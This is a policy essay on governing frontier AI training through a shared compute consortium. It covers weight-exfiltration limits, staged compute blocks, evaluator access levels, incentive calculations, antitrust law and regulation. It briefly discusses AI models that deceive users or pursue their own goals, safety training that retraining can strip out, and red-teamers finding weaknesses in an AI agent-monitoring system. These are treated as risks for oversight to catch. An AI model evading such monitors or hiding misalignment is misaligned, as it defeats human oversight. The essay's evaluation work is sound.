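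The operator can slow the copying of weights by limiting outgoing traffic. At two bytes per weight, the 500-billion-weight model fills one terabyte. At 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy it out in 13 minutes, probably before anyone had read the alert. At 10 megabits a second, it would take more than nine days, or a little over two if the thief compressed the file to a quarter of its size. To move its own weights, a member would need the operator to lift the limit, so the operator would also have some control over the last step of the run.

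### What the operator can see

Once the run begins, the operator has good evidence of its size. It bills by the chip-hour, so it knows how many chips the developer used and for how long. Even at top speed, 40,000 chips could do at most 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, two and a half times the planned total. (Less precise arithmetic can roughly double the maximum.)

Network traffic indicates what kind of work the chips are doing. During pre-training, chips exchange results in a steady, repeated pattern, whereas chips that serve customers answer many short, separate requests. Post-training is harder to recognise because the model spends much of it generating answers, as it would for customers. The logs also record who signed in, which files arrived or left, and when the job stopped.

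But the operator would see almost the same pattern whether the developer trained on ordinary text or added a large collection of virus genomes. It could not tell from the chip-hours what the model had learned, whether the model would deceive its users, or whether the developer had reported its test results honestly. Somebody would need access to the model to check these things.

### Three blocks of compute

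The European code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as the minimum for most outside evaluations, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. That is 28 calendar days. If the chips stood idle during two rounds of tests, at $2 an hour each, the delay would cost:

40,000 × 24 × $2 × 56 days ≈ $108 million

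The run itself would cost about $173 million at the same price, so few developers would accept this. Dividing the run into 30-day blocks avoids the problem. The developer saves a copy of the model on day 30 and starts the second block while evaluators test the copy. The evaluators finish on day 58, and the panel has two days to decide whether to open the third block. A second round of tests, on a copy saved on day 60, ends just before the run does.

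However, the evidence is always one block old. By day 60, the model has had twice as much training as the copy the panel is judging. The developer should therefore also run short automated tests every few days, and the contract should state in advance which results require the operator to pause the job. Otherwise, the operator would have to argue about what a worrying score means while training continued.

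Releasing compute in blocks works best early in the run. After the first block, the operator still controls two thirds of the compute, but by the start of the last block the developer has most of a model. CHIPS Act payments also followed milestones, but unlike those payments, compute already used for training can't be recovered.

### How much access evaluators need

Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access for evaluators, which a contract could use for the checkpoint tests and the final evaluation:

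| Level | What evaluators can do | Time | Suitable for | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black box) | Question the model, read its reasoning, switch off safety filters, test saved copies | At least 20 working days | Small updates and low-risk models | Hidden abilities may escape notice |
| AL2 (grey box) | Also retrain the model on their own data and see the probabilities of its answers | At least 20 working days | Large jumps in ability | Evaluators could work out parts of its design |
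| AL3 (white box) | Also inspect and change its internal activity, and read full internal test reports | More than 20 working days | Release decisions that depend on the result | Highest risk of theft and most staff time |

A small calculation illustrates the difference between the first two levels. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. Evaluators who ask 1,000 times will probably never see it:

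0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

With AL2, they could read the probability of that answer directly if they knew which answer to look for. Retraining the model on their own data can also bring out abilities that safety training has only hidden.

Charnock and colleagues think that frontier companies could already offer AL2 without serious security risks. When they wrote in January 2026, the access companies gave fell well short of this. Two evaluators had received less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and outsiders had apparently not yet tried white-box methods on any closed model.

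*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study by the British defence institute RUSI with support from Google, uses the same three labels but defines them somewhat differently. It puts the model's unedited reasoning in AL2 rather than AL1. Its AL3 includes full access to the weights, while Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could do white-box work through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. A contract that promised only "AL3 access" could therefore lead to a dispute, so listing each permission separately would be safer.

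Hurel and colleagues also describe the risks of giving outsiders this access. The model could be stolen, or an evaluator might reconstruct its abilities, tamper with it, learn how to get around its safeguards or expose data by accident. An attacker might steal the evaluator's password, and an account might stay open after the work had ended. Accounts that expire automatically and permissions limited to the task deal with several of these risks with little effort. A shared site also helps because evaluators can work on the consortium's own machines without taking the model away.

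The consortium's security audit should cover its evaluators as well as its members, because attackers already target evaluators. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, disclosed in its *Updates* that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems. It believes they got nothing sensitive. To limit the damage from a leak, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and allows only the researchers directly involved to discuss an unreleased model, under a code name (METR, 2026).

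### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic has recently gone further than the access levels require. In October 2026 it began giving METR staff access like that of its own employees, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The six evaluators have company equipment and desks and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, as Boero emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

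Redaction can remove most of the evidence that makes a report convincing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

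Deep access lets evaluators learn more, but it also leaves them with more that they cannot publish. Anthropic has a fair point about competitors, and publishing methods for faster AI research could be dangerous. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the methods for judging whether humans could lose control of AI are too unsettled for outsiders to rely on an evaluator's verdict. If evaluators publish their evidence, other scientists can check the reasoning, developers can copy each other's safety methods, and everyone can see which evaluators do good work.

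A consortium could partly satisfy both arguments by sending the unredacted report to the panel and publishing as much of it as possible. It would have to keep anyone who worked for a competing member off the panel. The contract should also give the panel, not the developer, the final say on redactions.

Independence requires more than publication. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies have given it free access and computing credit. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR still has too few staff and is socially close to people at AI companies, which METR acknowledges. Gyges's strongest objection is that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has there. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside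 banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

A consortium could fix the problem of revocation quite easily by making evaluation a term of the compute contract, so that a developer that ended the evaluators' access would lose its next block of compute. The panel could choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on all users. A levy of 1% on this run would raise about $1.7 million. Paying evaluators this way would do less about their social ties to developers, because the people who understand frontier models well enough to test them have often worked with the people who build them.

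### The limits of a pass mark

The simplest evaluation condition would let a run continue if an independent evaluator judged the risk of catastrophe to be low. Anthropic would have met this condition in October 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the models it had in July.

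But they agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have thought.

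The review was fairly light. It took place before the new arrangement gave METR's staff wider access, and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. A deeper investigation might have provided either more or less reassurance about the safeguards.

A verdict based on a model's limited abilities is sensible for that model, but it soon becomes outdated in a training run meant to increase those abilities. Evidence that a model could not carry out a complex cyberattack on day 30 would not show that it still couldn't on day 90. A verdict based mainly on strong safeguards might have lasted longer, although a more capable model could find ways around them.

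The choice of test also matters, because a model could pass a test of present danger and fail one designed to give warning of it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for that risk.

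The panel would learn more from separate answers to three questions:

1. Could the model cause serious harm if its safeguards failed?
2. How well did the safeguards hold when evaluators attacked them?
3. Would the tests have detected a problem if there had been one?

A "no" to the first question could be enough to open the next block, but only up to a stated amount of further compute. After that, the developer would need new tests or good evidence on the second question. Direct attacks on safeguards can produce such evidence fairly quickly. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and had found several new weaknesses.

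### Releasing the weights

By day 90 the developer has its model, and the consortium's main remaining control is over where the weights go. The final evaluation can take another 20 working days without leaving the chips idle, since other members can use them. If the panel is satisfied, the developer might serve customers from the consortium's site, where the operator can still disconnect the model. The developer might also move the weights to another cloud, which would need its own security audit, or publish them.

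Published weights need the strictest test, because anybody can retrain them. At a minimum, evaluators should have AL2 access so that they can retrain the model and see whether its safeguards survive. A model that refuses to help with a biological weapon may comply after a little further training, and its developer could not correct this once the weights are published.

Developers that keep their weights private could also use further training to get around the conditions. One per cent of this run's compute is about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 rented chips could supply in 36 days. After the model had passed its final evaluation, a developer could use that much compute to teach it new skills or remove its safety training. The contract could require a new evaluation after any substantial further training, wherever it took place, but the consortium would depend on the developer or another cloud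 provider to report the training.

Developers can also split the original run between sites. If a developer did 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the consortium and the same amount at a commercial cloud, neither site would record a run above 10²⁶, although the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁶. Any threshold should therefore count all the compute that has gone into a model, including the training of the weights it started from. The operator would have some evidence of a split, because a file of about a terabyte would have to enter or leave the site.

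The operator could also record a digital fingerprint of every large set of weights at the gate and ask other providers to watch for the same file. This would help trace exact copies, but changing even one weight produces a different fingerprint. To follow a model through further training, providers would need to share records of who had trained it and for how long, and the consortium's contract does not require commercial clouds to do this.

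## When a member would comply, leave or take control

A developer that signs a contract like this will still compare what it gains by keeping the terms with what it gains by breaking them or going elsewhere. Members of the older consortia, and users of the newer public programmes, had very different amounts to lose:

| Case | Entry | Votes | Allocation | Exit | Strongest sanction | Main capture, or risk of it |
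|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH | American chipmakers that paid dues | Board led by members | Staff places by contribution | Two years' notice; members kept what they had learned | Withheld grant instalment | Large members directed public money |
| EUV LLC | Chipmakers that paid; officials kept out Japanese toolmakers | Companies in charge | Rights to the inventions | Closed before a key promise fell due | Refusal of a licence | Members cared about machines, not where ASML built them |
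| Intel's CHIPS Act award | Contract with the Commerce Department | None | Money by milestone | Repayment | Clawback | Government became a shareholder and eased the terms |
| Concorde | Treaty between two states | Both had to agree | Equal work and cost | No exit clause | Claim for damages | Keener partner kept the project going |
| Airbus | Consent of the partners | By share | Work roughly in line with government loans | Sale of the stake | Refusal of the next loan | National manufacturers protected their work |
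| Intelsat | Treaty open to states | By use, up to 40% each | Capacity at equal prices | Rival systems possible after consultation | Expulsion | Largest member and its company, Comsat |
| F-35 | Payment towards development | Joint board, but an American programme office | Competition among suppliers | Turkey lost jets it had paid for | Removal | Control by the United States |
| NAIRR | Research proposal | None for users | Expert review | Free | Suspended account | Dependence on donated computing |
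| US federal AI sites | Winning bid for a lease | None | Land | Private land nearby | End of the lease | Government put speed first |
| EU gigafactories | Winning bid with an EU-controlled coordinator | Public bodies approve changes of ownership | Minority of the time for public buyers | Customers can take their weights | End of payments or contract | Dependence on large customers |

Voting rules explain little about when members complied, left or took control. The sanctions that worked best withheld something the member still needed, such as a licence, a grant or an aircraft. A government, not the other members, usually made the decision to withhold it. Attempts to take back a benefit already delivered were more likely to end in negotiation. Members were harder to remove when they were guaranteed a share of the work, and easier to replace when they had to compete for it.

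### Three tests

Let *B* be what membership is worth to a developer compared with its best alternative, and *c* what it costs to meet the safety condition. Let *p* be the chance that the consortium detects a breach, and *L* what the developer would lose by exclusion. Then:

- The developer joins if *B* ≥ *c*.
- It complies if *p* × *L* ≥ *c*.
- The consortium enforces the condition if excluding the developer costs it less than tolerating the breach.

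Here is an invented example. A consortium rents a developer 8,000 chips for 90 days at $1 an hour below the market price. The safety condition would delay the developer's product, which would cost it $50 million. The discount is worth:

8,000 × 24 × 90 × $1 ≈ $17 million

A developer that intended to comply would not join. Even if the market price were $2 an hour and the consortium provided the chips for free, membership would be worth only about $35 million. But a developer that planned to ignore the condition might well join, because it would lose no more than the discount if it were excluded. It could gain from joining even if it were certain to be caught. A consortium that offers only cheap computing may therefore attract members that intend to cheat.

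Now suppose that no other compute is available and exclusion would cost the developer $200 million. A 50% chance of detection is then enough:

0.5 × $200 million = $100 million, which is more than $50 million

The developer would comply even if a breach carried only a 25% chance of exclusion. It would face that chance if inspectors caught half of all breaches and the panel punished half of those, so the consortium has limited room to hesitate.

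The loss from exclusion also shrinks during the run. If it fell in proportion to the remaining compute, it would be about $67 million on day 60, and deterring a breach would require a 75% chance of exclusion. In the last 22 days the loss would be less than $50 million, so even certain exclusion would not deter a breach unless the consortium also controlled the finished weights.

The cost of compliance depends partly on what competitors do. In July 2026, senior figures at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. The statement mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's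 dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting although both would be better off if neither did. If the delay in the example cost only $20 million when every competitor waited too, a 10% chance of a $200 million exclusion would be enough to offset the saving from cheating. The consortium would still need a penalty, because without one the developer would save money by cheating.

The third test depends on how quickly the consortium could find another customer. If a developer paying $2 an hour breaks the rules on day 30 and is excluded, the consortium loses $23 million if the chips sit idle for the remaining 60 days, but about $5 million if somebody else takes them after two weeks. If a public buyer would withhold a $10 million payment when the consortium ignored a proven breach, that could change the consortium's decision in the second case but not the first. A chip shortage therefore helps,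 because it makes exclusion worse for the developer and cheaper for the consortium.

### The outside option in 2026

Frontier developers can use far larger sites than any consortium is likely to offer them soon. A large European gigafactory is required to reach only 150 megawatts after its expansion. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the largest site at the time, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at 946 megawatts, more than six times as much.

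The gap is probably wider than that. Creatives Unite's *EU opens bidding for up to seven AI Gigafactories* says the tender's 150-megawatt minimum includes the systems that keep the hardware running, which would normally mean cooling. Epoch AI's figures exclude cooling. It usually assumes that cooling and other overheads add 20–40% to the power of the computing equipment, so a gigafactory at the minimum might have 107–125 megawatts for its chips. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which has since overtaken Colossus 2, would then be eight to ten times as large. Epoch AI expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time, and an error of that size would not close the gap. Winning bidders may build more than the minimum, but Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028, when some gigafactories may just be opening.

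A large site may have no spare capacity, and a developer that lost its place at short notice might wait months for chips. But developers sometimes rent from competitors. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI owns. A frontier developer with several long contracts elsewhere would therefore lose little if a gigafactory expelled it, while one that had planned its whole next training run there could lose a great deal.

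Start-ups and universities are in a different position, as three more invented users show. The developer and the start-up get a discount of $1 an hour, while the university gets free time worth $2 an hour. Exclusion costs each of them whatever it was saving:

| User | Compute | Value of membership | Cost of compliance | Chance of exclusion needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | 8,000 chips for 90 days | $17 million | $50 million delay | None is enough |
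| Start-up | 500 chips for 60 days | $720,000 | $100,000 for outside tests | 14% |
| University group | 100 chips for 30 days | $144,000 | $5,000 of staff time | 3.5% |

A consortium could thus use occasional checks to enforce modest conditions on small users. This is worth doing because a start-up would need few chips to adapt an existing model for dangerous biological work. But these conditions would have little effect on the largest training runs. To influence those, the consortium would need to offer something scarcer than a discount, such as a power connection years earlier than a developer could get one elsewhere.

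### Four ways to lose control

A consortium's largest customer can influence it without a majority of the votes. Suppose one developer uses 40% of the capacity and provides 40% of the income. The consortium could limit the developer's vote to 20% and exclude it from decisions about its own breaches. But if the developer left, the other members' fees would have to rise by two thirds to cover the same costs (1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67), and they would know this when they voted. Limiting each user to 15% of the capacity would reduce the increase to 18%, but would also prevent anyone from using the whole site for a frontier run. A promise by public buyers to rent an expelled user's chips would weaken the developer's influence more. For 8,000 chips at $2 an hour, this would cost the buyers at most $35 million over 90 days.

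The gigafactories have no such protection, and their rules on users have already become looser. In June, EuroHPC JU's preliminary *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) limited users to like-minded countries and required EuroHPC's own approval for high-risk access from elsewhere. The final call dropped the limit to like-minded countries. This will make the sites easier to fill, though EuroHPC may have had other reasons for the change.

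Seconded staff are harder to avoid, because many of the engineers who understand frontier training work for the companies that would be members. An engineer on loan might excuse a risky method because the home company uses it too, or return there with knowledge of a competitor's model. Independent evaluators can judge the test results instead, but they cannot question a training job that the engineers never recorded. Permanent staff should therefore keep the usage records and control access, while seconded engineers tune the machines. Public inspectors are another option. OpenAI wants the federal government, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to lead the testing of the most advanced systems. Government testers would not be on loan from a developer, though some might hope to work for one later.

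With national workshare, the pressure for leniency comes from governments, because a country that hosts part of the project has jobs and tax revenue to protect. Fixing the penalty in the contract leaves less to negotiate, but the penalty has to be large enough to deter violations. With a 50% chance of detection, it would take a penalty of $100 million to outweigh the $50 million delay in the example. The penalty should fall on the developer, not the site. The operator could end the developer's reservation and sell the hours to someone else, and the host country would keep its data centre. This would not work if the operator had broken the rules, for instance by deleting records, unless a second operator was ready to take over.

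Publishing waivers is a weak defence against a government that puts speed first. President Trump, for example, openly revoked the safety terms for federal AI sites. Publication works better against quiet favours, because competitors that had waited for their own tests would have good reason to complain. If a government doesn't mind the publicity, someone else must be able to refuse the waiver, such as a legislature or a second government that shares the cost.

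### Can rivals legally agree to restrain training?

Competitors that set joint limits on training may break antitrust law. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal without weighing them this way. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint pause could fall into this group, because rivals would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

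Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a safety argument about AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who never bought the product, but few company lawyers would want to test this.

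The risk depends on how the parties arrange the pause:

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each signs separately with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Intermediate, because one company's failed test can stop another's work |
| Developers promise each other to pause | High |

Features such as firm commitments, verification and penalties make a pause effective, but they also help prove that the companies made an agreement. A compute consortium could reduce the risk if a public owner set the conditions, each user signed separately, and a failed test stopped only the developer that failed it. A rule that members voted on, and that also limited what they trained on commercial clouds, would be much riskier. But the consortium would need a rule like that to stop members from moving their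 runs elsewhere.

Customers have already sued over something much looser than a consortium. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers filed a proposed class action six days later. The subscribers argue that the companies' agreement was illegal and will make paid subscriptions less valuable. They accept that a company may slow down on its own, or ask the government for rules or an exemption.

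Such a claim could greatly increase the cost of compliance, because successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If a court found that a pause had cost each of 10 million subscribers $10, the companies would owe $300 million, six times the cost of the delay in the earlier example.

Companies also have less official guidance than they used to. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. The agencies took comments on a replacement until 21 May 2026, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026). Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that guidance would not be enough, because it cannot stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. The article favours a bipartisan bill introduced on 23 July, and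 its writers' institute advised the bill's sponsors. The bill would protect companies that coordinate a delay to deal with certain serious risks, including weapons and loss of control over AI. They would have to notify the Justice Department first, and in court they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to reduce those risks. Senators also sought to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).

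An antitrust exemption has powerful opponents. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption, because the combination could protect them from new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Outside the government, Hanley and Rao (2026) likewise call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

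The worry about newcomers is justified. A $1 million evaluation would add less than 1% to the cost of the $173 million training run described earlier, but it would cost the start-up in the table more than its entire discount. Large developers that designed the tests could make them expensive enough to keep small competitors out. A consortium could prevent this by setting lighter tests for small runs and paying for all tests from a levy on compute. It would also help if no developer chose the tests.

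The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust experts about safety cooperation. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. Some suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. These letters can take months, which is too slow for an urgent discussion between researchers but might be acceptable for a data centre that takes years to build. A consortium could ask for one before its members signed.

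*Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that states can authorise safety coordination without breaching federal antitrust law. Courts generally allow private companies to rely on such permission only if the state clearly authorises the conduct and actively supervises it. A state would therefore need officials who could examine the consortium's decisions, as well as a law approving them in advance.

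### Would regulation make a consortium unnecessary?

One of the Chamber's experts thought that developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives, and that the best policy was to regulate AI in advance. A law would cover developers that would never join a consortium, and the government would not have to offer them cheap chips in return for their consent. It would also largely remove the antitrust problem. Felstead explains that companies obeying a legal duty to stop are not conspiring with each other.

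But a law still has to pass the second test. A single penalty under California's SB 53 is at most $1 million, so even certain detection could not deter a developer that would save $50 million by avoiding a delay. The AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $300 million for a developer with a turnover of $10 billion, and a 17% chance of paying it would be enough to outweigh the same saving.

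Supporters of a consortium can reply that a regulator will detect little if it relies on companies' own reports, whereas a consortium's operator has its own usage records. The operator's staff would also learn how frontier training works by running the machines. And a consortium can reward careful developers, for example with earlier access to chips, whereas a regulator relies mostly on penalties.

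Regulators could acquire most of these abilities. A law could require every large cloud provider to keep the same usage records and to suspend a job when an inspector ordered it. A public institute could hire experienced evaluators or pay outside ones. The rewards are harder to copy, but they matter least to developers that already have plenty of compute. Regulation with large penalties is therefore the better foundation for frontier developers, and a consortium is mainly useful for trying out inspections and rewarding developers that accept more than the law requires. A few conditions on shared machines could be enough for start-ups and universities, and would probably burden them less than a law written for the largest companies.

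A government that opposes safety rules in principle is unlikely to insist on them as a landlord or customer, so a consortium that relies on that government probably can't substitute for regulation. President Trump, for example, rejected the companies' calls for regulation in September 2026. A consortium in that position would do better to get its money and its conditions from a state or an allied government.
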